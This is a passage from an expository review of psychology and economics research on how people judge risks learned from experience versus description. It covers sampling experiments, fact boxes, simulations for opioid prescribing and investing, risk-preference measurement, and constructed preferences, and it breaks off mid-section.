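Klingebiel and Zhu calculate how confident she can be, assuming that before sampling she considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. If she then sees y wins in n draws, her beliefs about the true probability follow a beta distribution with parameters y + 1 and n − y + 1. The sure 3 is better on average if the chance of winning 32 is below 3/32, or about 9.4%. After she sees one win in ten draws, the parameters are 2 and 10, and the probability that the chance is below 3/32 is about 28%. That probability is zero for someone who reads that the chance is 10%. Samplers may therefore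 have a reason to take the 3 that readers lack, even when both groups see identical frequencies.

In two experiments, with 214 students and 299 online workers, Klingebiel and Zhu attributed 33% of the gap to this need for inference. They attributed the other two thirds to whether people drew samples themselves or saw a record of them, but this larger part is uncertain. The odds of a choice that gave the rare event little weight were 1.36 times as high for people who drew their own samples as for people who saw a record. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.96 to 1.95, so the data are compatible with no difference.

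The 33% estimate covers only samples of at least five draws in which the person saw both outcomes of the gamble, so it excludes the most obvious effects of small samples. Klingebiel and Zhu first tested the people who drew their own samples and later recruited the other two groups. Only the later participants were randomly assigned, to either records or stated probabilities, so the comparison between those two groups is the more reliable one.

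An experiment by Cubitt and colleagues (2022), which Klingebiel and Zhu cite, also supports the idea that inference matters. People drew complete samples of 40, and those who knew that the sample represented the probabilities perfectly chose differently from those who did not.

### What memory adds

People who sample must also remember what they saw. Some theories assume people store individual draws and recall some of them when they choose, recalling recent draws more easily. Others assume people keep only a running impression of each button and adjust it after every draw. Suppose someone moves her impression a fifth of the way toward each new result. A 32 on the first of seven draws then has only about a quarter of the influence of a 32 on the last. Both kinds of theory can explain why a rare outcome that someone has seen might count for little, without assuming that she misjudges its probability.

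If people's forgetting what they saw contributes to the gap, a record of past draws should shrink it. Kopsacheilis (2017), in *The role of information search and its influence on risk preferences*, tested this at the University of Nottingham with 118 people in three groups. One group read the probability of drawing each of two colours from a deck of cards. The other two groups drew cards to learn how common each colour was, and found out only afterwards how much each colour was worth. When they chose between the deck and a sure amount of money, one of these two groups could see a table of up to 57 past draws.

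Both groups that drew cards were less willing than readers to gamble on a rare prize. When the rare outcome was winning nothing, people without the table gambled more than readers, while people with the table did not differ significantly from readers. Kopsacheilis concludes that the table narrowed the gap.

The weighting curves point in the same direction but are less conclusive. All three groups overweighted rare events on average. The median γ was 0.49 for readers, 0.52 for people with the table and 0.67 for people without it, so overweighting was weakest among those who had to rely on memory. However, the difference between the two groups that drew cards was not statistically significant.

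These people sampled more than most, with a median of 30 draws, and missed one of the colours in only 10% of cases. The experiment is therefore a useful test of what remains of the gap when sampling error is small. It can't isolate the effect of memory, though, because the table also showed all the draws at once, much as a description would. How many digits people could remember did not predict how much they sampled.

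Wulff and colleagues also note that people can report the frequencies they saw fairly accurately, at least when researchers average their answers, so severe forgetting is unlikely to explain the gap. In Klingebiel and Zhu's experiments, samplers could see all their past draws. The estimated difference between drawing a sample and reading its record remained, but it was too uncertain to establish that anything beyond memory and sampling error contributed.

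## What does the gap show about human judgement?

Much of the gap is compatible with good judgement. Sampling often gives people different evidence than reading a description does, and it is reasonable to choose differently on different evidence. Only the part of the gap that remains when samplers and readers have the same information can count as inconsistency. Psychologists also use the contrast between description and experience to argue more broadly that written problems have made people look worse at statistics than they are, and that choices between gambles measure a person's attitude to risk poorly.

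### Is the gap irrational?

The gap can be called irrational because a rational choice depends only on the options and what the person wants, so it should not change with how she learned about the options. The two groups in Haifa faced the same options, yet the share choosing the $4 gamble differed by 52 percentage points. If the groups were alike to begin with, at least 52% of the students would have gambled after sampling but not after reading.

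A rational choice depends on what the person knows about the options as well as on the options themselves, and the argument's weak point is the claim that only the options matter. Someone who draws seven zeros from the 32-point gamble has good reason to take the sure 3, even though the gamble has the higher expected value. The gamble is worth considering for someone who has read that the chance of winning is 10%. Neither person has made a mistake, and each might have made the other's choice if given the other's information.

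Stopping after seven draws may have been reasonable. Wulff and colleagues note that the best number of draws depends on how much people mind the effort, how much they care about choosing correctly and what they expect the options to be like. In the 2004 experiment, the better option in the $4 problem was worth only 0.2 points more on average, or 0.4 cents. The students couldn't know in advance that so little was at stake, but clicking for several more minutes would hardly have been worth the effort. In the pooled data, people also adjusted how much they sampled, drawing more when they could lose and less in the second half of a session.

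Accurate samples don't fully solve the problem either, because a sampler doesn't know that her sample is accurate. She also can't rule out an outcome she hasn't seen, such as a large loss. By contrast, standard theories of rational choice usually assume that a person knows every possible outcome, as Aydogan and Gao note.

Their own urn experiment is a fairer test because both groups could know the exact probabilities. The groups still weighted rare prizes differently, which is hard to defend as rational unless the samplers lost count.

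However, the experiment counts against the readers' judgement at least as much as the samplers'. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk in economics, people can value money however they like but must weight each outcome by its probability. For the rarest prizes, the readers broke this rule and the samplers came closer to following it. The experiment was small, so it is only modest evidence of inconsistency, and it doesn't suggest that experience is the main source of error.

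### Who chooses the better option?

If experience brings people closer to expected utility theory, they might also choose better options after sampling. The meta-analysis seems to support this. People who read descriptions chose the better option 55% of the time, while people who sampled chose it 66% of the time if they had seen every outcome and 89% if they had missed one.

These percentages define the better option differently. For readers, it is the one with the higher true expected value, while for samplers it is the one with the higher average in the draws they saw. The person who draws seven zeros and takes the sure 3 therefore counts as choosing correctly, although the gamble has an expected value of 3.2. This is why people who missed an outcome have the highest score, even though they knew the least about their options.

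The 2004 results look different when both groups are scored by true expected value. Averaged over the six problems, readers chose the better option 51% of the time and samplers only 41%. The samplers did better in just two problems, the ones with an 80% chance of winning or losing 4, where giving the rare event little weight happens to favour the better option. The groups were small. The options were also nearly equal in value, so the samplers lost very little. Still, which group looks better can depend on how their choices are scored.

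The comparison also overstates the benefit of experience because the amplification effect makes the option with the better average easier to spot. When Wulff and colleagues looked only at cases in which the samples closely matched the true probabilities, the two groups faced choices of similar difficulty. They differed moderately in how often they chose the better option, 68.9% against 63.0%.

The rates measure how often people choose the option with the higher average payoff, which is only one possible goal. A person who dislikes risk can reasonably prefer a sure 3 to a gamble worth 3.2 on average, so a low score does not necessarily mean poor judgement.

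### Are people bad at statistics?

Unlike a choice between gambles, a probability problem has a correct answer. Psychologists have reached opposite conclusions about how well people solve such problems. In 1967, Peterson and Beach reviewed more than 160 experiments and concluded that the rules of probability were a good starting point for explaining people's inferences. In 1974, Tversky and Kahneman argued that people rely on a few mental shortcuts, or heuristics, which sometimes lead to severe and systematic errors. The second view became far more influential. By August 2020, the 1974 article had 15,159 citations in one large database, compared with 497 for the 1967 review.

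Lejarraga and Hertwig (2021), in *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality*, attribute part of this reversal to a change in methods. Researchers in the 1960s often had people watch evidence arrive piece by piece and revise their estimates as they went. Suppose one bag holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another holds the reverse. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, returning each one before the next draw. Every red chip multiplies the odds in favour of the mostly red bag by 7/3, and every blue chip divides them by 7/3. After eight red chips and four blue, the odds are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, a probability of 97%.

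People in such experiments usually changed their estimates in the right direction but by too little. In the 1970s, researchers more often gave people a written summary of all the evidence and asked for a single answer. Lejarraga and Hertwig examined 604 experiments on four topics, including judgements of this kind, and found that written problems dominated after 1974.

*A description–experience gap in statistical intuitions* (Schulze and Hertwig, 2021) extends the argument to babies and animals, which can't read and so have to learn from experience. In one kind of experiment, a baby watches someone draw several balls from a box without looking and then sees what is in the box. Babies as young as eight months tend to look longer when the balls drawn don't match the contents, which suggests that the mismatch surprises them. Great apes can also choose sensibly between food items drawn from two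 jars with different mixtures. By contrast, Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article showed more than a dozen errors in adults, and all but two of its tasks relied entirely on descriptions.

This pattern suggests that the format matters, but it can't show how much, because the studies of babies, apes and adults also differed in the difficulty of the problem and the kind of answer they required. Looking longer at a box, for example, is easier than calculating a probability. The two exceptions in the 1974 article show that experience doesn't prevent errors. In one of them, people listened to a list of names and judged whether it contained more men or women, and their answers depended partly on how famous the named men and women were.

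### One problem in two formats

A better test gives similar people the same problem in both formats. Schulze and Hertwig (2022), in *Experiencing statistical information improves children’s and adults’ inferences*, did this with 100 adults and 100 children aged 8 to 11, who each solved two kinds of problem. Half of each age group received only written problems, and the other half also saw the information on cards.

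One kind required Bayesian reasoning, which means revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Suppose 10% of people have an illness. A test is positive for 80% of those who have it and for 10% of those who don't. The probability that someone with a positive result is ill is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 47%.

The same problem is much easier with 100 cards, each representing one person. Eight cards show an ill person with a positive result and nine show a healthy person with one, so the answer is 8 out of 17.

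The other kind tested the conjunction rule, which is that two things can't be more likely to be true together than either is alone. People often break this rule when one of the two fits a stereotype and the other doesn't.

In the card version, an experimenter shuffled the deck, drew the cards one by one and laid them out in groups. The table below gives the percentage of problems people answered correctly.

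| | Adults, written | Adults, cards | Children, written | Children, cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian reasoning | 18% | 79% | 3% | 53% |
| Conjunction rule | 48% | 95% | 19% | 84% |

The improvement was large enough that children using cards outperformed adults given written problems. This is strong evidence that people can get a written problem wrong and still be capable of the reasoning involved.

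The card experiment is weaker evidence that experience itself helps, because the cards changed several things at once. The people with cards gave answers as frequencies, such as 8 out of 17, while the others gave probabilities or ranked the possibilities. Schulze and Hertwig cite a meta-analysis in which written frequencies alone raised the share of people who solved Bayesian problems by about 20 percentage points. The cards also stayed on the table in groups, so people could count them instead of remembering what they had seen. Only exact answers scored a point in the Bayesian problems, which favours a format that allows counting.

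The adults with cards also had an experimenter beside them who read the problem aloud and answered questions, while the adults with written problems worked alone. Adults got the cards when an experimenter was available, rather than being assigned at random. The experiment is evidence that cards, frequencies and help together improve judgement, but we can't tell how much of the improvement came from seeing the cards one at a time.

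Schulze and Hertwig answer the general objection about difficulty by arguing that tasks based on experience should, if anything, demand more memory and attention. That argument doesn't apply to the 2022 experiment, where the cards greatly reduced how much participants had to remember. Schulze and Hertwig also acknowledge that performance may differ little between the two formats when researchers match the difficulty of the tasks.

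The cards had another advantage over the two buttons because people saw the whole deck, which contained every outcome in the right proportion. People can therefore reason better with a complete deck and still make worse choices after a small sample.

### Is there such a thing as a person's risk preference?

Researchers often treat risk preference as a trait that makes one person consistently more willing to take risks than another. The description-experience gap makes this trait harder to measure. In Haifa, the samplers looked less risk averse than the readers on the $4 gamble but more risk averse on the gamble to win 32, so researchers can't apply the same correction to every choice.

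The trait may still exist, because a change of format could shift everyone's choices and still leave the most cautious people more cautious than the rest. To find out, researchers need to compare the same people across different measures and over time.

*Three gaps and what they may mean for risk preference* (Hertwig, Wulff and Mata, 2019) discusses the description-experience gap alongside two other measurement problems. The first is a gap between self-report and behaviour. People's answers to different questions about their risk-taking tend to agree, but their choices in different behavioural tests do not. The second is a gap in stability, as self-reports remain fairly consistent over several years and results from behavioural tests do not.

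Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide the most extensive figures on these two gaps in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*. They combined data from 33 long-running surveys, covering 579,114 respondents and 358 measures of risk preference. They sorted the measures into three types and estimated the reliability of each, meaning the share of the differences between people that is not random error. They also calculated how strongly measures of the same type correlate, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement.

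| Type of measure | Example | Reliability | Average correlation within type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported attitude | How willing a person is to take risks | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Self-reported frequency | Number of alcoholic drinks in the past week | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Behavioural test | Share of risky choices in a lottery task | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Self-reports were much more reliable than behavioural tests, which fits the 2019 review. But the average correlations between different types of measure were only about 0.1 or less. This was true even for the two kinds of self-report, so the earlier claim that self-reports correlate with one another holds mainly for questions about attitudes.

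One reading is that people have a stable risk preference but researchers measure it badly. Hertwig, Wulff and Mata lean this way for self-reports, which they interpret as evidence of a moderately stable trait that is partly general and partly specific to areas of life. Behavioural tests might miss this trait because they are short and unfamiliar, or because people's answers also depend on their skill with numbers.

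The other reading is that no single trait underlies all these measures. A person's attitude to risk, her drinking and her choices between lotteries may have different causes. How often she drives dangerously, for example, depends partly on whether she owns a car. She may also form some preferences only when a researcher asks about them.

A rough calculation shows that random error can't be the whole explanation for the low correlations. Even if two measures capture exactly the same trait, random error limits their expected correlation to the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For self-reported attitudes and behavioural tests, this is √(0.61 × 0.25), or about 0.39. For the two kinds of self-report, it is about 0.60. The actual correlations are 0.1 or less, far below both limits.

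Bagaïni and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a different way. Differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed. Whether both measures were of the same type explained 7.5%, and whether they concerned the same area of life, such as health or investment, explained 11.2%.

These results favour the second reading if "risk preference" is meant to cover everything from smoking to lotteries. People may still have a narrower trait, a general attitude to risk that they can report fairly consistently. It is less certain whether that attitude predicts later behaviour, because few studies have compared the measures with outcomes such as hospital visits, investments or arrests.

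## Does experience teach people about risk better than numbers do?

Experience does not reliably teach people about risk better than numbers do. Simulations, which let people see outcomes without facing the consequences, have helped people answer hard probability questions, and doctors who used one later reported prescribing slightly fewer opioids. But in three medical trials, people who used simulations understood the figures no better than people who read a clear table, and a large replication found no advantage to using simulations for investment decisions.

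### Tables and simulations

A good description of a risk gives frequencies that readers can compare. *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* describes two versions of a story about mushrooms that researchers published with BBC News in 2019. One version reported that eating more than two portions a week lowered the chance of mild cognitive impairment by 50%. The other reported about 9 diagnoses per 100 people who ate that much, compared with 19 per 100 people who ate less than one portion. Only the second version shows how common the condition is, because a 50% reduction could also mean a fall from 2 cases in 10,000 to 1.

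A fact box applies the same principle to medical treatments. It is a table that compares the benefits and harms among people who had a treatment with those among people who had a placebo or an alternative. Every figure uses the same denominator, such as 100 patients.

In simulated experience, learners use a display instead of a table. They draw outcomes from a known distribution, such as the possible returns on an investment fund, much as people do with the buttons in the sampling procedure.

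A simulation can show a learner many more outcomes than ordinary experience can in the same time, and nobody gets hurt. If 2 in 10,000 children have a seizure caused by the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, Hertwig and Wulff calculate that a doctor would have to give 3,466 vaccinations to have an even chance of seeing one. A computer can simulate that many almost instantly.

Someone learning about a risk from a simulation can still miss rare outcomes if she stops early, as many people did in the sampling experiments. A designer can prevent this by showing hundreds of outcomes at once, but the display then starts to resemble a graph. A simulation also reproduces any error in the data behind it.

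A simulation usually doesn't convey what an outcome feels like. Olschewski, Luckman and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Future of Decisions From Experience* that people experience side effects as pain or discomfort, not as numbers. When people choose between medicines with harmful side effects, they seem to pay less attention to the probabilities and more to how they feel about the worst outcome.

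### Probability questions

In *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes*, Hogarth and Soyer (2011) asked when experience leads to more accurate probability judgements than description does. They call a description transparent if people understand it well. They call experience kind if it gives an accurate picture of the risk, and wicked if it misleads. A transparent description should be better than wicked experience, so they tested whether kind experience is better than a description that is hard to understand.

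In the first experiment, also reported in *Experiencing simulated outcomes* (2010), people with different levels of statistical training answered seven well-known probability problems with and without a simulation. In the second, people used the results of a statistical analysis to judge investments. Even those who knew little about statistics gave accurate answers after watching the simulated outcomes.

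The birthday problem shows why simulated experience might help. In a random group of 25 people, the chance that at least two share a birthday is about 57%, which surprises most people because the calculation isn't obvious. Someone with a simulation can estimate the chance without that calculation by generating many random groups of 25 and counting how many contain a match.

These results support using simulations for problems that people struggle to solve from a description, but they do not show that a simulation is better than a description people already understand. Schulze and Hertwig's card experiment has a similar limit because the cards replaced written problems that most people got wrong.

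### Investment decisions

Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley (2013), in *The Role of Experience Sampling and Graphical Displays on One's Investment Risk Appetite*, had people divide $100 between a risk-free fund and a risky one. The researchers compared a numerical description, a sampling display, a graph and a "risk tool" that combined these formats. People using the risk tool drew possible returns at random, and each draw was added to a graph. They put more money into the risky fund than people who read the description, and estimated its average return and chance of a loss more accurately.

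Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger (2015) found something similar when people sampled returns from a distribution they had already read about. Sampling considerably improved their understanding, and many then chose riskier products. They did not regret the extra risk afterwards.

However, taking more risk is an improvement only if people had been too cautious, and it would be a mistake if the risky fund were a bad investment.

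The effect may also be short-lived. In *How Persistent are the Effects of Experience Sampling on Investor Behavior?* (2017), Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger had people invest over several periods. Those who started with a description needed some time to settle but ended up taking about as much risk as those who started with a simulation. The simulation had no detectable effect on how much people traded.

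The strongest evidence against the earlier findings comes from *Can simulated experience be harnessed to help people make investment decisions?* (2024), which reports four online studies with 3,804 people. The researchers rebuilt the four formats from the 2013 experiments and asked Kaufmann for feedback on them. They planned for 173 people per condition, two and a half times the earlier average.

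In the two main studies, people divided their money between a deposit and a stock over 20 periods. In the first study, the stock had a higher average return than the deposit. In the second, the stock had a 2% chance in each period of a crash that would wipe out about 70% of the investment, and this risk made its average return slightly lower than the deposit's. Some people began with one of the four formats, while others first invested for 20 periods without help. The table shows the average share of money they then put into the stock.

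| Format | Good stock, no earlier experience | Good stock, earlier experience | Crash-prone stock, no earlier experience | Crash-prone stock, earlier experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 51% | 50% | 47% | 40% |
| Sampling | 50% | 53% | 52% | 54% |
| Graph | 55% | 51% | 53% | 49% |
| Risk tool | 53% | 52% | 56% | 48% |

With the good stock, the format had no detectable effect on how much people invested, how risky they thought the stock was, or how informed and confident they felt. With the crash-prone stock, people who read the description were the most cautious, and caution was the better choice on average.

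People who read the description in this second study had an advantage because they didn't have to do the calculation themselves. They were told that £100 would grow to an average of £115.43 in the stock, compared with £117.91 in the deposit. People who sampled had to work this out from the returns they happened to see, and they could go back to investing after trying just three ways of dividing their money.

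The larger replication found no effect on either understanding or behaviour, so a general claim that simulations make people better investors no longer has good support. It does not prove that the original results were wrong, since its participants were British adults working online for small bonuses, and the researchers excluded more than a fifth of them for inattention.

### Opioids and vaccines

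The medical trials measured what people knew about a treatment and what they reported doing months later. *Educating physicians on strong opioids by descriptive versus simulated-experience formats* (Wegwarth, Spies and colleagues, 2022) reports one trial with 300 general practitioners and another with 300 pain specialists. All the doctors worked in Germany and regularly prescribed strong opioids for chronic pain not caused by cancer. There is little evidence that these drugs help such patients in the long term.

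The researchers randomly assigned each doctor to a fact box or a simulation. The fact box hid each number until the doctor moved the mouse over it, so both formats required some activity. In the simulation, the doctor pressed a play button and watched the totals for benefits and harms change over 12 months of treatment. This is a looser kind of simulated experience than sampling outcomes one patient at a time.

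The doctors then estimated how many patients out of 100 would experience each of two benefits and four harms. An estimate counted as correct if it was within 15% of the true figure. Both formats improved the estimates by similar amounts, but many were still wrong. Among general practitioners, 46% of the fact-box group and 47% of the simulation group correctly estimated the figure for dizziness, but only 9% and 5% did so for pain relief. The one clear difference was among pain specialists, where 30% of the fact-box group correctly estimated the risk of falls and fractures, compared with 15% of the simulation group.

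The doctors' behaviour differed more. Nine months later, they reported how many of every 100 patients with chronic pain received each treatment. The table shows the average change since the start of the trial.

| Treatment | General practitioners, fact box | General practitioners, simulation | Pain specialists, fact box | Pain specialists, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong opioids | −2.2 | −3.9 | −1.4 | −3.3 |
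| Weak opioids | +1.4 | −3.8 | +0.6 | −2.3 |
| Measures to reduce opioid use | −0.4 | +1.9 | −0.6 | +6.5 |

After adjusting for earlier prescribing, Wegwarth and colleagues estimated that in both trials the simulation reduced the number of patients prescribed strong opioids by about 2 per 100 more than the fact box did. Both 95% confidence intervals excluded zero.

But the doctors reported their own prescribing, and nobody checked their records. The follow-up survey also showed each doctor her stated intention and asked her to adjust it, which may have encouraged answers that matched the intention. Nearly 30% of the doctors had dropped out by then. Fewer than 5% of the doctors ran the simulation more than once or used its filters, so the trials mostly tested the effect of a single viewing.

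Even if the difference is real, experience may not be the cause, because the simulation also showed how the drugs' benefits and harms developed over time. A fact box with separate columns for 3, 6 and 12 months might have worked just as well, but the trials did not include one.

Wegwarth, Wind and colleagues (2021), in *Educating Pharmacists on the Risks of Strong Opioids With Descriptive and Simulated Experience Risk Formats*, ran a similar trial with 300 German pharmacists and also asked how they felt about the overall balance of benefit and harm. The pharmacists learned the figures better from the fact box than from the simulation. When they estimated how many patients out of 100 get meaningful pain relief, the correct answer was 41. Their average estimate fell from 84 to 67 after the fact box and from 85 to 73 after the simulation, so both groups remained far too optimistic.

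The fact-box group had better knowledge, but the two groups' overall views of the drugs changed by similar amounts. The share of pharmacists who thought the harms at least equalled the benefits rose by 14 percentage points after the fact box and 10 points after the simulation, which was not a significant difference.

The study is weak evidence that the simulation changed how pharmacists counselled patients, though the researchers concluded that it did more than the fact box. After nine months, the simulation group reported recommending three of four alternatives to opioids more often than at the start, while the fact-box group reported an increase for only one. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they recommended any of the four, and a significant change in one group and not in the other doesn't establish that the first group changed more. The follow-up also included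 only 133 pharmacists, most of whom reported no change in how often they recommended any given alternative.

Wegwarth, Mansmann and colleagues (2023), in *Vaccination Intention Following Receipt of Vaccine Information Through Interactive Simulation vs Text*, studied 1,255 unvaccinated adults in Germany who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Their intention to get vaccinated increased more after an interactive simulation than after a text with the same information. This suggests that a simulation can be more persuasive than text, but the result concerns intentions, and many people who intend to get a vaccine never do.

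### When experience teaches the wrong lesson

Outside a simulation, a long period without harm can lead people to the wrong conclusion about a risk. Hertwig and Wulff give the example of South Korea, whose northern neighbour carried out 147 missile tests between 1984 and March 2020. An American columnist who woke up in Seoul to news of a launch in 2017 heard no sirens and found his hotel's breakfast room full. Yet South Koreans responded quickly and forcefully to COVID-19 while many other countries hesitated. Five years earlier, they had lived through an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, which the authorities had handled badly.

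Hertwig and Wulff suggest that experience explains both responses. That is plausible, but we can't separate what individuals learned from what the government learned in this example. The calm about missile tests may also be justified. A record of 147 tests is good evidence that the next test will be harmless, although it is weak evidence about the chance of a war.

The people who live near Mount Vesuvius show more clearly how a safe record can mislead. Nearly 800,000 people live in the zone most at risk, and the volcano last erupted in 1944. Hertwig and Wulff model a resident's experience with Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every possible daily risk as equally likely. After n safe days and no eruptions, the probability that the next m days will also be safe is

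(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

Someone who has lived there for 20 years has seen about 7,300 safe days. From that record, the rule gives a probability of more than 99.9% that tomorrow will be safe, but only about 50% that the next 20 years will be. The rule is far too simple to forecast eruptions, as Hertwig and Wulff acknowledge, but it shows that the same experience can justify confidence about tomorrow without justifying a decision to stay for decades.

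Experience can also mislead when harm takes a long time to appear. Smokers may feel well for years before lung cancer develops, and workers may not notice hearing damage until long after the noise that caused it. Olschewski and colleagues note that people may feel the effects of environmental decisions only after years or decades, whereas participants in experiments usually see the result of a choice immediately. A simulation can help by showing a year of treatment in a few seconds, as the opioid simulation did.

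A third problem arises when people choose their own samples. As in the partial-feedback procedure, someone who has bad luck early on, such as a bad first meal at a good restaurant, may never go back and find out that it was only luck. Someone who has a good first meal at a bad restaurant will return and discover her mistake, so bad luck distorts people's judgement for longer than good luck does. Hertwig and Wulff call this the hot-stove effect, after the cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too.

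The caution that follows a bad experience can fade if people can't avoid the activity. Hertwig and Wulff describe a study of young drivers who drove more carefully for at least two months after a severe collision. Risky driving increased again in the third month, although it stayed below its level before the collision. Caution can also fade between generations. In a study of 1,300 settlements, people moved to safer ground after major floods, but the next generation moved back toward the river.

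People also interpret their experiences through what they already believe. Olschewski and colleagues cite research in which living through a flood changed people's response to climate change only if they thought climate change had caused the flood.

### Warnings before and after safe experience

People often have both a description and experience of a risk, and when the two conflict, they tend to rely on experience. Hertwig and Wulff cite an analysis by Erev and colleagues of 14 well-known patterns in how people choose from descriptions. Most of these patterns disappeared or reversed after people had made a few choices with feedback, even though they still had the full description.

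The timing of a warning also matters. In experiments by Barron, Leider and Stack (2008), a warning had less effect on people who had already taken the risk several times without harm. According to Hertwig and Wulff, an early warning may work better partly because it leads people to make a safe first choice, which then becomes their habit. The effect of an early warning can still weaken as people have more safe experiences.

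Ignoring a late warning can be reasonable. Someone who has done an activity safely 200 times and is then told only that it is dangerous has good evidence that harm is rare, provided any harm would have appeared by now. If she is instead told the accurate probability of harm, her safe record adds almost nothing, and she should believe the warning. Two people who receive the same warning and have the same experiences should reach the same conclusion, whichever came first. Reaching different conclusions would be inconsistent, unless the early warning changed what its recipient went on to do and see.

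The replication with the crash-prone stock gives some evidence against the idea that experience makes people ignore descriptions. The people who read the description after investing for 20 periods put 40% of their money into the stock, less than any other group. But about a third of them would have already seen a crash, since each period had a 2% chance of one. The description also had no detectable effect on their first investment after reading it, so its effect appeared only over later periods.

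Hertwig and Wulff propose that warnings for people with a long safe record acknowledge this experience and explain why it can mislead. Such a warning could give the risk over many exposures. Someone who takes a 1 in 1,000 risk of injury 500 times has a 39% chance of at least one injury, even though each single risk seems negligible. Warnings should also avoid emphasising how many people ignore the danger, because readers may conclude that ignoring it is normal. Researchers don't yet know whether warnings designed around people's experience work better than ordinary ones.

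### Choosing between the formats

The evidence favors a table or written description when people need exact figures, since the fact boxes matched or outperformed the simulations in all three opioid trials. Description is also the safer choice for rare disasters that may not occur in a short simulation. It works best when it gives frequencies with a common denominator and people see it before they get used to taking the risk.

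The evidence favours simulation when people can't work out the answer from a description, as with Hogarth and Soyer's probability problems. Simulation may also be better at changing what people do about a harm that develops slowly, but the evidence for this is mainly doctors' own reports in the opioid trials. For investors, the evidence no longer favours simulation over a clear description, and the description was more useful when the stock could crash.

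## Why is a general preference harder to state than a concrete choice is to make?

A person making a concrete choice compares a few options in front of her. A general preference has to cover options she has never considered, so she may have to work it out when someone asks. She may also be wrong about what drives her choices. A question such as "How important is price?" has no definite answer until she knows how much the prices differ. These difficulties do not come from the description-experience gap.

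### Three contrasts that are easy to confuse

The gap concerns how people learn probabilities. Two other contrasts sound similar, and the table illustrates all three with a person looking for a flat.

| Contrast | One side | Other side |
|---|---|---|
| Stated or sampled probabilities | She reads that 10% of trains are late | She takes the train for a month and sees how often it is late |
| Imagined or lived outcomes | She imagines an hour's commute every day | She has commuted for an hour a day for a year |
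| General or particular questions | "How important is a short commute to you?" | "Would you take the flat at 900 a month that is 40 minutes away, or the one at 1,100 that is 10 minutes away?" |

These contrasts can vary independently. A person may know exactly how often a train is late but not know how spending an hour on it every day would feel. A question about two particular flats is concrete, but someone who has lived in neither has to answer it from a description.

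Experiments on the gap vary only how people learn the probabilities. In Haifa, both groups of students answered particular questions, and neither had lived through the outcomes before choosing.

A concrete case described in words is still a description. If it includes a small stated probability, people may overweight that probability just as they do when they read about a gamble. The fact that people choose differently after experience is therefore not a reason to ask them about concrete cases instead of principles. Any advantage of concrete questions has to come from something else.

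### Preferences that form while people answer

Researchers often assume that people already have settled preferences and that a careful question will reveal them. *Knowing What You Want* (2011) calls this an article of faith among those who study values, choices and attitudes.

Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviewed two decades of experiments that count against the idea that people retrieve their preferences from memory. He begins with Tversky and Thaler's comparison of three views of preference to three baseball umpires. The first umpire calls the pitches as he sees them, as if people perceived their own values imperfectly. The second calls them as they are, as if people knew their values directly. The third says the pitches are nothing until he calls them. Tversky and Thaler thought the third view fitted the evidence best, and Slovic agrees that people often construct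 a preference while answering.

The main evidence is that people can give different answers to two questions that should reveal the same preference. In an experiment by Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, people considered two road-safety programmes. Programme X would save more lives than programme Y but cost more per life saved. When people chose between them, 67% picked X.

Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two programmes equally attractive. Suppose the cost of X was missing and someone wrote $30 million. X actually cost $55 million, so her answer implies that she would find it too expensive and choose Y. Only 4% of people gave answers that implied they preferred X.

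If people had a fixed exchange rate between money and lives, both methods should have revealed it. Slovic suggests that choosing leads people to look for a good reason, and saving more lives is an easy one to defend. Filling in a number makes them think about the trade-off. Researchers have found similar reversals with gambles, where many people choose one but put a higher price on the other.

This evidence helps explain why a concrete choice is easier to make than a general preference is to state. A person can pick programme X because it saves more lives, without deciding how much a life is worth. To state a general preference that someone else could apply to other programmes, she would need to put a value on a life that holds for all of them. The evidence doesn't show that concrete choices are more trustworthy than general statements, because the 67% came from a concrete choice.

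Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, write that people cannot know what they want in every possible situation, so they construct specific preferences from more basic values. Constructed preferences therefore need not be arbitrary. On this view, a person may be certain that she wants both safe roads and low taxes, and can easily say so, but not know how much of one she would give up for the other.

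Slovic applies the idea mainly to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. Someone who has bought the same coffee every morning for ten years probably doesn't have to construct her preference for it.

### Limited insight into one's own judgements

A person with a settled preference may still describe it wrongly. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 argument that people have little direct access to the causes of their judgements. When people explain a judgement, they often rely on a plausible theory about what should have influenced it. The theory may happen to be right, but it will miss any influence they would not think of. The paper also cites an experiment in which people explained choices they had not made.

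Researchers measure this kind of insight with a method called policy capturing. Suppose a person rates 60 flats that differ in rent, size and distance from work. A researcher then uses statistics to estimate how much each attribute influenced her ratings, and compares these inferred weights with the weights she reports. Slovic and Lichtenstein discussed such comparisons in 1971, as did Reilly and Doherty in 1992. Chen and colleagues summarise this research as showing that people's insight is real but partial, and that it depends on how researchers measure it.

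People's reported weights can differ from their inferred weights even when they understand themselves. A person may judge inconsistently, which makes her inferred weights unreliable. The researcher may also have measured the wrong thing. If she says that space matters most to her and means high ceilings and large windows, a researcher who measures space by floor area will wrongly conclude that she doesn't care about it.

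A concrete choice doesn't require self-knowledge. Someone can prefer one flat on sight without correctly understanding why. This makes choosing easier, but they may still be influenced by things they would reject if they noticed them.

### "How important is price?"

Some general questions are hard to answer because they leave out necessary information. Baron (2000) observes in *Measuring value tradeoffs* that people readily say health is more important than money without paying much attention to how much of each is involved.

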